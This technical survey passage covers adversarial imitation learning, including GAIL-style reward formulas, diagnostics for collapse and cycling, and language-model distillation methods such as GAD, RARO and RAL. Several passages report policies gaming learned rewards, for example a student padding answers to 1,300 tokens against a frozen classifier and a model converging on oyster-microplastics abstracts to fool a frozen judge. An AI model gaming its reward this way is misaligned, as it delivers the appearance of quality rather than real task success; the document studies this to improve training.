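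None of these theorems therefore covers the last policy of a typical deep implementation. Of these, only the theorem of Cai and colleagues guarantees that the last policy converges, and it requires linear dynamics and exact gradients. The local stability result for GAIL also covers the last policy, but only with exact gradients, a separate score for each pair and a start close enough to the desired state. A system could save its policies and draw one at random for each episode. This would match the output of the mixture theorems but would not by itself meet their other assumptions.

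## Collapse, and how to tell it from cycling and noise

A run can also fail by collapsing, which means that the reward stops carrying usable information or the policy stops responding to it. Collapse and cycling can look alike on a plot of the learner's return, but they need different fixes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for GANs, where instability can appear as divergence, cycling or mode collapse, in which the generator produces only part of the variety in its data.

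In imitation, collapse takes four main forms:

- Saturation: the classifier becomes nearly perfect, and its reward is flat or erratic where the learner acts.
- Gradient explosion: the policy's updates become so large that they destroy what it has learned.
- Partial coverage: the policy reproduces only some of the expert's behaviour.
- Survival or termination bias: the sign of the reward pays the learner for long or short episodes, whatever it does in them.

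### When the classifier is almost always right

Early in training, a classifier can often recognise the learner's behaviour with near certainty. The effect on the learner depends partly on the formula that turns D into a reward. The table adds two formulas to the usual three, where x = log D − log(1 − D) is the classifier's score. FAIRL, from Ghasemipour and colleagues, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from AIRL. An automated search, described below, produced DAIL's formula.

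| Method | Reward | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| GAIL, alternative reward | log D | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| AIRL | log D − log(1 − D) | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| FAIRL | −x exp(x) | 0.05 | 0 | −455 |
| DAIL | ½ sigmoid(x) (tanh(x) + 1) | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

GAIL's and DAIL's rewards flatten out as D approaches 0, where the classifier rejects the learner's pairs. GAIL's reward is only 0.009 lower at D = 0.001 than at D = 0.01, while log D and AIRL's reward are 2.3 lower. As D approaches 1, log D and DAIL's reward flatten out, while GAIL's and AIRL's keep growing by 2.3 for every tenfold reduction in 1 − D. FAIRL's penalty grows more than tenfold with each such reduction.

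A steeper reward formula doesn't necessarily help when the classifier is saturated. Cross-entropy training pushes down the score of a learner's pair with a strength equal to D, so at D = 0.01 it hardly adjusts the score. The remaining differences between scores then depend largely on how the network extrapolates. These differences barely change GAIL's reward, but log D turns them into large and partly arbitrary differences in reward. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which magnifies small differences in GAIL's reward along with their errors.

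### Training the classifier against a frozen policy

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* reports three experiments on saturated and erratic rewards. The experiments use adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method related to GAIL that classifies pairs of consecutive states instead of state-action pairs. A simulated humanoid learned to walk from 74 motion clips.

In the first experiment, the researchers stopped updating the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the classifier to distinguish the policy's motions from the clips. The classifier reached an accuracy of 1 within 75 iterations. Its output D for the policy's motions fell to almost zero, as did the slope of D with respect to the classifier's inputs. The small slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because the slope of D is D(1 − D) times the slope of the score, so it vanishes near D = 0 even if the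 score is still steep. The policy also receives only reward values, not this slope.

In the second, they stopped training the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples but kept training the classifier. The rewards varied widely between runs of the same policy, though less for policies trained longer. Some of this variation may be useful, since one policy can walk well in one run and stumble in the next. In the third, they altered the expert's motions by increasing amounts. The classifier's average output fell with distance from the originals, as it should, but its standard deviation was large compared with the average.

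These experiments cover only the first sixth of the 60 million training samples. AMP also still worked despite the ease of perfect classification. Its final error in body pose was lower than the non-adversarial alternative's on four of six tasks and equal on one. *NEAR* suggests that the constantly changing inputs in normal training may keep the classifier from becoming perfect, but leaves the question open.

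*PDM* (2026) traces early saturation in legged-robot imitation to a few features that easily separate the reference motions from the learner's. To prevent this, it trains a second policy to track the reference motions with the same robot model and simulator, and uses that policy's noisy runs as the expert data. Making the expert's motions physically feasible reduced the gap in classifier scores only slightly. With noisy runs, all the input features contributed to the classifier's output. However, more action noise made the tracking less accurate, so avoiding reward saturation trades off against expert precision.

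A classifier can also have nearly ideal loss and accuracy while its reward is nearly useless. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark for a table game with pegs and a ball, GAIL's classifier had a loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%, close to the desired 0.69 and 50%, but the learner played badly. Such a loss indicates that the learner closely matches the expert only if the classifier is the best response to the policy. Here the training procedure sometimes froze the classifier, depending on its accuracy, and the classifier's input was limited to single moments of play. When the researchers varied the distance between peg and ball, the classifier's score fell steadily as the distance grew. It had correctly learned that experts stay near the ball, but staying near the ball is not enough to play well.

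The opposite problem is a classifier that trains too little. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one classifier step per policy step can leave the reward noisy and easy to exploit. It uses several classifier steps instead, stores old examples and clips extreme rewards.

### Rewards that pay for time

GAIL's positive reward can favour a detour even if the classifier detects it. In the two-state task of Kostrikov and colleagues, suppose the learner returns to the first state once before reaching the goal. The best classifier then has D = 0.5 for the step from the first state to the second, 0.67 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. The corresponding GAIL rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the detour's total discounted reward is 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route, because the detour collects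 the first reward twice.

In some tasks this bias accounts for much of the learner's score. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper with an untrained classifier that output one half for every pair. Without using any demonstrations, the learner scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Learning a reward for ended episodes fixed the problem. A run with constant reward is therefore a useful baseline, since a rising return may have nothing to do with imitation.

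AIRL's reward can have either sign, but it is strongly negative when the classifier easily recognises the learner. At D = 0.01, the reward is −4.6 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is −291 for an episode of 100 steps and −44 for an episode of 10 steps, so the learner gets a higher return by falling over early. Short episodes may then make the learner even easier to recognise.

### Exploding gradients with deterministic policies

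Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, combined GAIL with three algorithms for deterministic policies (DDPG, TD3 and SD3) and two for stochastic policies (PPO and a method based on SAC). They ran each 11 times on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker. All three deterministic algorithms failed in some runs, typically near the start, and those runs never recovered. The stochastic policies always converged, but about ten times more slowly.

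On Walker, SD3's gradients exploded in 4 of 11 runs and PPO's in none. If both algorithms were equally likely to fail, all four failures would occur with the same algorithm about 9% of the time. The failures on the other tasks make chance a less likely explanation.

Wang and colleagues explain the explosions with a theorem. They model a deterministic policy as a normal distribution around h(s) whose standard deviation σ shrinks to zero. They then argue that the gradient estimate goes to infinity whenever the expert's action a differs from h(s). For a one-dimensional action, the key factor in their formula is

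π(a|s) (a − h(s)) / σ²

The fraction does go to infinity, but the proof doesn't account for the density π(a|s) in front of it, which shrinks much faster. If a and h(s) differ by 1, the product is 0.24 at σ = 1 and about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ at σ = 0.1. The product grows only if the difference is about as small as σ, reaching 24 when both are 0.1. So the formula gives large gradients when the policy almost agrees with the expert and vanishing ones otherwise.

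DDPG, TD3 and SD3 don't use this kind of gradient estimate. They change the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so the critic is a more plausible source of the explosions. In several deterministic runs, the classifier's output came extremely close to 1, where GAIL's reward grows without limit. A critic that learns from huge or sharply peaked rewards can become very steep.

Wang and colleagues' remedy also fits this explanation. They clip GAIL's reward at 5, which affects only pairs with D above 0.993. With γ = 0.99, this limits the total discounted reward to 500. Clipping reduced the number of failed SD3 runs on all three tasks, and SD3 still needed only about a tenth as much data as PPO.

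Wang and colleagues also argue that AIRL's reward is safer than GAIL's because it exceeds any given limit over a narrower range of D. This is true, but for a limit of 5 the range is only 0.7% narrower. If AIRL's reward does prevent explosions, some other property must be responsible.

### Learning only part of the expert's behaviour

Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, while the learner goes left with probability 0.999. The best classifier has D = 0.33 for going left and 0.998 for going right, so GAIL's rewards are 0.41 and 6.2. The learner gets the higher reward only if it goes right, and in a batch of 100 attempts there is a 90% chance that it never does. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

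Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe another version of the problem, in which GAIL averages several strategies into behaviour that no expert would show, such as driving into the obstacle. They attribute it to an assumption in GAIL that all demonstrations show a single kind of behaviour. But GAIL's payoff doesn't depend on this assumption, and its minimum is still at the expert's full mixture. The policy can cause the averaging, for example if it draws its steering angle from a single normal distribution, which can't represent two separate peaks. InfoGAIL, an extension of GAIL, gives the policy an extra input that selects which behaviour to perform.

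### A reward formula found by search

Most reward formulas come from a divergence that someone chose. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes an automated search for a better formula. The search started with the formulas of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL and with log D, and a language model repeatedly combined pairs of formulas into new ones. To score each candidate, the researchers used it to train a policy on a miniature version of the game Space Invaders. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's behaviour, which is the average distance that probability mass would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours.

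The winner, DAIL, reduced this distance by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the return by 12.5%. It also beat all four starting formulas on two other miniature games. On five simulated robots it had the highest mean score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. The next table compares DAIL's and GAIL's scores, averaged over the three games, under different classifier regularisers. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the expert.

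| Regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL wins in three of the five rows, with or without Space Invaders, the game on which the search ran. Leaving that game out shrinks DAIL's lead with weight decay from 0.20 to about 0.06.

The proposed explanation is that DAIL gives almost no reward for poor behaviour. During training, most of the learner's pairs had scores x between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that the researchers associate with nearly random behaviour. At x = −2, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at x = 0, while DAIL's is less than 1%. DAIL is therefore even more prone to saturation than GAIL, and it probably needs a classifier whose scores stay moderate.

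DAIL probably does not work by damping cycles. Near the desired state, its reward rises 0.375 times as fast as the classifier's score, compared with 0.5 times for GAIL. In the one-state game, the lower rate slows the rotation a little but does not change the damping.

DAIL's reward is never negative, so it still favors survival. The search may have selected for this bias, because it ran on a game in which episodes vary in length and longer ones are usually better. On the simulated robots, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the bias couldn't help, and DAIL's advantage was smaller.

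### Other reasons for an oscillating return

With a long horizon, even a small fluctuation in the policy, whatever its cause, can make the return swing widely, as in the car example.

The policy's learning algorithm can also be unstable by itself. *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (2019) shows PPO oscillating and diverging on a simple task with a fixed reward and no classifier. As the policy became nearly deterministic, its gradients grew very large. An entropy bonus stabilised training but worsened final performance, and limiting policy updates more tightly only delayed the problem. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) reports that, under a fixed reward, a single large update can make performance collapse.

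A reward learned in advance doesn't guarantee consistent results either. *NEAR* learns its rewards before the policy starts training, though it switches between several of them. On five of its six tasks, its final pose error varied more between runs than AMP's.

Conversely, a cycle can leave the return unchanged. If both actions in the one-state game have the same true reward, the return stays constant however far the policy swings.

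The period of the oscillation is a more informative clue, because random fluctuations have no regular period. In the linear one-state game, a small loop takes about 18 units of time, or 1,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Halving both learning rates should double the number of steps.

More direct tests examine the two players separately. The table lists the outcomes one would expect.

| Test | Cycle | Saturation | Stable partial coverage | Unstable policy learning |
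|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy, train the classifier | Reward reverses between opposite phases | Near-perfect accuracy on new data | Only the missing behaviour scores high | No regular reversal |
| Freeze the reward, train the policy | Oscillation stops | Little change or aimless drift | Little change | Oscillation continues |
| Compare the mixture of past policies with the expert | Much closer than single policies | Still easy to tell apart | Same behaviour still missing | Closer only if the errors cancel |
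| Estimate the duality gap | High for the current pair, low for the average | High for both | Flat and above zero for both | Irregular |
| Plot the path angle | Bump near the later point | No consistent pattern | No bump | No consistent pattern |

### Freezing one player at a time

To test for a cycle, one can save a policy at a peak of the oscillation and another at a trough, then train a new classifier against each. In the one-state game with p = ½ and a logistic classifier, a policy with θ = 2 leads to u = −2 and a policy with θ = −2 leads to u = 2, so the two rewards push the policy in opposite directions. In a larger problem, a cycle should make the two rewards negatively correlated over the same set of state-action pairs.

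The test needs demonstrations that the classifier hasn't trained on. Otherwise a classifier that has memorised a few recordings looks the same as one that has found a real difference between the policy and the expert. If accuracy is near 100% on the new data, removing input features one by one can show which of them distinguish the policy from the expert. If accuracy stays near 50%, the policy may match the expert, or the classifier may be too weak to detect the difference. Testing a larger classifier that also takes earlier states as input can help to tell these two cases apart.

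The second test freezes the reward, continues to train the policy and its critic, and tracks the return under the frozen reward, not the true one. In the linear one-state game, any frozen u other than zero drives the policy steadily to a single action, so the oscillation stops but the policy ends up worse. If the return under a frozen reward continues to oscillate, the policy's learning algorithm or the critic can produce the oscillation without updates to the classifier. If the oscillation stops, the changing reward was necessary for it, but this doesn't prove that the players were cycling, because an erratic classifier would give the same result.

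### Evaluating the mixture of past policies

A mixture's return is the average of its policies' returns, so it can't show whether the mixture is better than those policies. In the circling run that starts at θ = 2, suppose action 1 has a return of 1 and action 2 has a return of 0. The policy's return then swings between 0.12 and 0.88, and the mixture's return is 0.5.

A new classifier is more informative. Over a full cycle, the mixture of policies picks each action half the time, exactly like the expert, so no classifier can tell the two apart, although most individual policies are easy to recognise. The mixture should cover at least one full cycle, or it will contain too much of one phase.

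If a policy alternates between two of the expert's behaviours during training, a mixture of the policies from different points in training is better than any one of them. This alternation is often called unstable mode collapse in GANs, but here it counts as a cycle because each behaviour returns. Random errors that cancel out can also make the mixture better than its parts. A cycle can be distinguished from such errors by checking whether the policies repeat the same phases in the same order.

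### Estimating the duality gap

The duality gap is the total that the players could gain if each changed alone:

gap(π, D) = max over D′ of f(π, D′) − min over π′ of f(π′, D)

The gap is zero at a saddle point. In the circling run just described, with u limited to the range it visits, the gap moves between 1.27 and 2.29. The gap is zero for the policy and reward averaged over a full loop.

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed using the gap to monitor GAN training. They estimated it by training a new opponent for each player, starting from the current opponent. On clusters of points in the plane, the gap fell to zero in successful runs, but it was large and oscillated when the generator kept switching between clusters. When a GAN for handwritten digits produced only one digit, the gap was flat but above zero. A rise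 in the gap can also give a warning, as in one run without regularisation, where the gap was low until about 40,000 steps and then rose as the generator collapsed.

For imitation, the first term requires training a classifier against a frozen policy, and the second requires a full reinforcement learning run against a frozen reward. Grnarova and colleagues also use separate data for training the original players, finding the new opponents and measuring the gap, which is difficult with only four demonstrations. The first term alone takes less compute and still detects missing behaviour, but it can't show whether the current reward would push a good policy away.

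The estimate can be misleadingly low. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) points out that at a rest point the new opponents have no gradient to follow, so the estimated gap is zero even if the rest point isn't a saddle point. In the task where the learner has to go right twice, with a frozen reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a learner that always goes left could gain 1, but its gradient is zero. Sidheekh and colleagues therefore add a small random change to each opponent before training it. If that change makes the learner go right with probability 0.1 at each decision, it has a gradient to follow and can find the better policy.

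The gap can also stay above zero when training has converged successfully. In the earlier example f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, training can converge to the origin, but the player controlling x could still gain 0.125 by moving x to 1 while y stays at 0. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) introduces a modified gap for cases like this, where a GAN may not reach a Nash equilibrium.

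### Plotting the path angle

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) look for rotation directly. They save both players' parameters early in training and again near the end, and draw a straight line from the first point to the second. At points along the line and slightly beyond it, they compute the cosine of the angle between the joint update and the line's direction.

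In the game f = xy, suppose the line starts at (1, 0.05) and the later point is (0, 0.05), close to the rest point at the origin. The next table compares a system that only rotates around the origin with one that moves straight towards it.

| x along the line | Cosine, pure attraction | Cosine, pure rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0 (the later point) | 0 | 1 |
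| −0.1 | −0.89 | 0.45 |
| −1 | −1.00 | 0.05 |

Attraction makes the cosine change sign near the later point. Rotation produces a bump, because the updates run along the line only where the line passes close to the centre. Real systems usually show both. Before reading the plot, one should check that both players' gradients are small at the later point, because otherwise the run may not be near a rest point.

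Berard and colleagues found a bump for two kinds of GAN on a simple mixture of distributions, on handwritten digits and on small photographs. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian also had large imaginary parts. In most cases, though, the rest point was stable and the GAN produced good samples, so a bump shows rotation but does not show that the rotation prevents convergence. The generator could typically still have improved against a frozen classifier, as in the example with a positive duality gap.

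In imitation, noise makes the plot harder to read. If the noise in the estimated update is ten times as large as the update itself, the cosine shrinks to about a tenth of its true value, so one needs to average the updates over many batches at each point. The updates should also include the players' actual learning rates, since these affect the direction of the joint movement.

Changing the update rule is another check. In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a very simple GAN on small photographs with three rules, using the same starting point and step size. The players spiralled outwards with simultaneous updates, settled into a loop with alternating updates, and converged with extragradient steps. Adding an increasing penalty on both players' parameters to the simultaneous version turned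 the outward spiral into a stable loop, which shrank and finally disappeared. If an imitation run responds the same way, rotation is a likely cause of its oscillation. The extragradient version needs new data at every trial step, so it roughly doubles the interaction with the environment.

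## When the policy is a language model

The same loop can train a language model from examples of good answers. People or a stronger model write reference answers, and a classifier learns to distinguish them from the language model's answers to the same prompts. The classifier's score serves as the reward. This method suits tasks such as poetry, where good answers are easy to collect but no program can check whether an answer is good.

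### Tokens compared with motor commands

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. *rePIRL* (2026) uses this setup and gives each token its own reward. The transition is known and deterministic because the chosen token goes at the end of the text, whereas a robot's next state depends on physics for which the algorithm usually has no formula.

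Most systems give one reward per answer, so the whole answer counts as a single action and the problem is close to the one-state game. Longer answers don't automatically collect more reward, and the policy doesn't need a critic to estimate later rewards. Many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the critic's lag that made the linear one-state game spiral outwards.

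The resemblance has limits. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the expected reward isn't linear in the token probabilities, as in the task of going right twice. The network also shares its weights across all prompts, so correcting one answer changes others. And some methods give rewards within an answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares rewards for whole reasoning traces with rewards for intervals and single steps.

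Even though the transition is known, the classifier's gradient still can't pass back to the policy. The model samples each token from a finite list, and that sampling step isn't differentiable. The policy therefore learns from reward values alone.

The references also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and a dataset often has one reference per prompt. A classifier with a separate score for every answer could give D = 1 to the reference and D = 0 to everything else, and the policy would learn nothing. The method works only if the classifier's scores generalise to new answers. The local stability result for GAIL assumes a separate score for each answer, so it doesn't apply here.

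### GAD: a separate classifier

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train small models to answer like GPT-5-Chat, using only its text. Their method is generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The classifier starts as a copy of the student model with an extra output for a score g, and it raises

E[ log sigmoid( g(reference) − g(student's answer) ) ]

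The student's reward is g. *GLARE* (2026) uses a similar comparison, ranking a reference above several of the policy's own samples.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score for this pairwise loss is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving the answer to the student's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GRPO subtracts the constant, which leaves AIRL's reward. In the one-state game with p = ½, the pairwise loss also gives the same linearised equations as cross-entropy with AIRL's reward, and therefore the same damping.

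GRPO can undo some of that. GAD's version divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In the one-state game, that standard deviation is proportional to the size of u, so the division leaves only the sign of u. The policy then takes steps of the same size no matter how small the difference in reward is, and with a fixed learning rate it keeps stepping back and forth across the rest point.

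### RARO: one model in both roles

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a single language model as both policy and classifier. Their method, RARO, gives the classifier a question with one expert answer and one policy answer. It reasons in writing, then names the expert's answer or declares a tie. (The paper calls this role the critic, but it doesn't estimate long-run reward.)

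The policy receives a reward of 1 if the classifier mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The classifier receives 1 for a correct choice and, on the two mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie. On those tasks, it therefore does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The two rewards sum to 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict, so the game isn't zero-sum. If the classifier is never sure enough to choose, it always declares a tie. Every answer then receives 0.6, so the policy has nothing to learn from, however bad its answers are.

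The classifier is rewarded for correct labels instead of being trained to minimise cross-entropy, so its expected reward is linear in the probabilities it assigns. In the simpler version, which judges one answer at a time, this is exactly the linear payoff with rewards between 0 and 1, which has no curvature to damp cycling.

Both systems penalise the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen starting model. The table compares their training loops.

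| | GAD | RARO |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Separate network | Same network as the policy |
| Updates per round | One for the policy, then one for the classifier | One joint update |
| Warm-up | One epoch for both players | None |
| Replay of old answers | None | Half of the classifier's pairs |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 |

During GAD's warm-up, the student trains directly on the teacher's answers while the classifier learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two epochs of adversarial training follow, with eight student answers per prompt. RARO updates both roles in one step, so it has no step-size ratio in the usual sense, but it can weight their losses. The weights are equal on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, the classifier's loss has eight times the weight of the other. RARO leaves out GRPO's division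 by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The KL penalty is weak. If the starting policy is uniform, the penalty acts as an entropy bonus. In the one-state game with a logistic classifier, AIRL's reward and p = 0.9, a penalty weight of 0.001 then moves the rest point only from 0.9 to 0.8998 and adds almost no damping.

### What each part contributes

The next table shows the results of changing one part at a time. GAD's scores compare the student's chat answers with GPT-4o's, and 50 means equal quality. RARO's scores are the percentage of DeepMath problems that a model with 1.5 billion (1.5B) parameters solved.

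| System | Change | Score | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD, 7B student | No warm-up for the policy | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| GAD, 7B student | No warm-up for the classifier | 49.0 | 50.8 |
| GAD, 3B student | Cross-entropy instead of the pairwise loss | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| GAD, 3B student | 7B classifier instead of 3B | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| RARO | No replay | 35.4 | 41.3 |
| RARO | No written reasoning by the classifier | 35.9 | 41.3 |
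| RARO | Single answers instead of pairs | 36.9 | 41.3 |
| RARO | No tie option | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| RARO | Separate policy and classifier | 39.4 | 41.3 |

Training directly on the reference answers scores 49.2 for the 7B student and 35.7 on DeepMath. Without the classifier's warm-up in GAD, or without replay in RARO, the adversarial loop does no better than this simpler method. RARO's scores have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the last two changes may not matter.

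Without written reasoning, RARO's classifier declared a tie every time and the policy stopped learning, a collapse that the tie rewards make possible.

### Freezing the classifier

Ye and colleagues also trained a classifier on a frozen student's answers, then used it as a fixed reward. After around 300 steps, the student was exploiting this reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher's averaged about 330. They report no such exploitation when the classifier kept learning.

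The co-trained 14B student showed signs of a milder drift, though. Its answers on the main chat test averaged 439 tokens, up from 322 before training. Ye and colleagues chose which saved model to evaluate partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so the reported scores can't show how the other saved models behaved.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) describe another kind of exploitation in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. They asked a model for research abstracts without naming a field, while all the references were biomedical. The model's reward kept rising when the classifier was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to pick the real abstract from each pair. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a classifier trained alongside the model, nearly all abstracts became biomedical and their variety returned to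 about its starting level. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen classifier was a different model that had never trained on the references.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the classifier to named properties of an answer so that people can inspect the reward. It notes that a policy can still over-optimise this reward.

### Oscillation and replay

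Without replay, the reward of RARO's classifier began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps. Eventually the classifier output only ties and progress stopped. Cai and colleagues think the policy was cycling through patterns that the classifier had forgotten. With replay, training was steady on Countdown and DeepMath. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the classifier still oscillated. The score on separate test prompts also oscillated but rose overall.

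Ma and colleagues added replay to GAD. Half of each classifier batch came from the last 16 steps, while the student still learned only from its new answers. In one run of 748 updates, the classifier's accuracy on new answers fell below 50% once, versus six times without replay. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the grading model. The classifier's accuracy averaged about 90% in both versions, so neither run spent much time near the desired state.

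The one-state game only partly explains why replay helps. Suppose half of the learner's data comes from a buffer that changes very slowly. With a logistic classifier, AIRL's reward and equal learning rates, the eigenvalues for p = ½ change from −0.125 ± 0.217i to about −0.125 ± 0.125i, so the rotation slows while the damping stays the same. With a linear payoff, which is closer to RARO's, replay makes the players spiral outwards. Replay probably helps RARO because a neural network can forget old patterns while it trains on new ones. The game doesn't capture this because its classifier has a separate score for each action.

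Bou and colleagues combine several devices in their method, RAL. In their largest experiment, on grant abstracts, a third of the classifier's data is replayed, and a slowly updated copy of the classifier computes the rewards. The classifier also skips updates while its average accuracy is above 75%, up to 50 times in a row. Its accuracy on new abstracts still fell and recovered repeatedly, but its accuracy on old ones stayed high. This is evidence against a closed cycle, in which old strategies would work again, and suggests that the policy kept finding new strategies.

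The final abstracts were convincing. Biomedical researchers asked to pick out the generated abstract from a pair wrongly chose the real one 55% of the time, up from 44% before adversarial training. But the quality fluctuated during training, and Bou and colleagues list stability as a remaining problem.

### Bounded rewards and larger classifiers

RAL uses D itself as the reward, which stays between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) had already used the same reward in *Right in the Right Way* for VARL, which sets it to 0 if an answer fails an automatic check. They point out that unbounded rewards can make the policy's gradient estimates very noisy.

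They also show that, with the best classifier, maximizing the expected value of D minimizes the Vincze–Le Cam divergence between the references and the policy's answers. But the policy's update treats D as fixed, so it follows a different gradient. If the gradient also accounted for how D changes with the policy, the reward would be D². Using D as the reward lowers the KL divergence from the references to an equal mixture of the references and the policy's answers. Both divergences are zero only when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the references.

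Near D = ½, this reward rises a quarter as fast as the classifier's score. In the one-state game with p = ½ and equal learning rates, that is just slow enough to remove the rotation, and both eigenvalues are −0.125. RAL loses this benefit because its version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor in the reward.

Larger classifiers helped RAL but slightly hurt GAD. On four-digit multiplication, a 0.6B model reached 86% accuracy with a 0.6B classifier and 95% with a 4B one. Training on exact correctness reached 94%. The classifier's accuracy also approached 50%, which here does indicate a good policy, since most of the products were right. RAL's rule for skipping updates may explain why a stronger classifier did no harm, but RAL and GAD also differ in their tasks and losses.

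A classifier doesn't always learn what makes an answer good. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs using only the classifier's reward, it learned to make small, human-like edits but didn't fix more bugs. When the reward also included the automatic check, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. A multiplication answer, by contrast, is a single number with no style, so the classifier has to use its value.

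### The basis for the stability claims

Only experiments support the claims that GAD, RARO and RAL train stably. A derivation for RARO's single-answer version gives the same kind of reward gradient as ML-IRL, but it assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current reward and doesn't cover the pairs and ties that RARO uses. Ma and colleagues prove that replay makes the learned reward more accurate if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume that the reduction is this large, and their result concerns the reward in a single round, not the convergence of the game.

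The experimental evidence is also limited. GAD's adversarial phase lasted only about 1,600 steps, and Ma and colleagues measured the classifier's dips in a single pair of runs.

### Training without the loop

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the adversarial game. They collect the student's answers once, before training, and pair them with the teacher's. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, the student trains on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the student's without a separate reward model. SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, and training a 7B student took about 4 hours instead of 40. Replacing the student's initial answers with new ones during training lowered the scores.

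So the adversarial loop seems unnecessary for this kind of chat imitation, at least when the teacher is much better than the student. It seems more useful for reasoning tasks. In the RARO experiments, RARO solved 54% of Countdown puzzles, while three rounds of DPO with new answers each round solved at most 40%. The reference answers in these experiments contain no reasoning for DPO to imitate, whereas RARO rewards whatever reasoning leads the model to a convincing answer.
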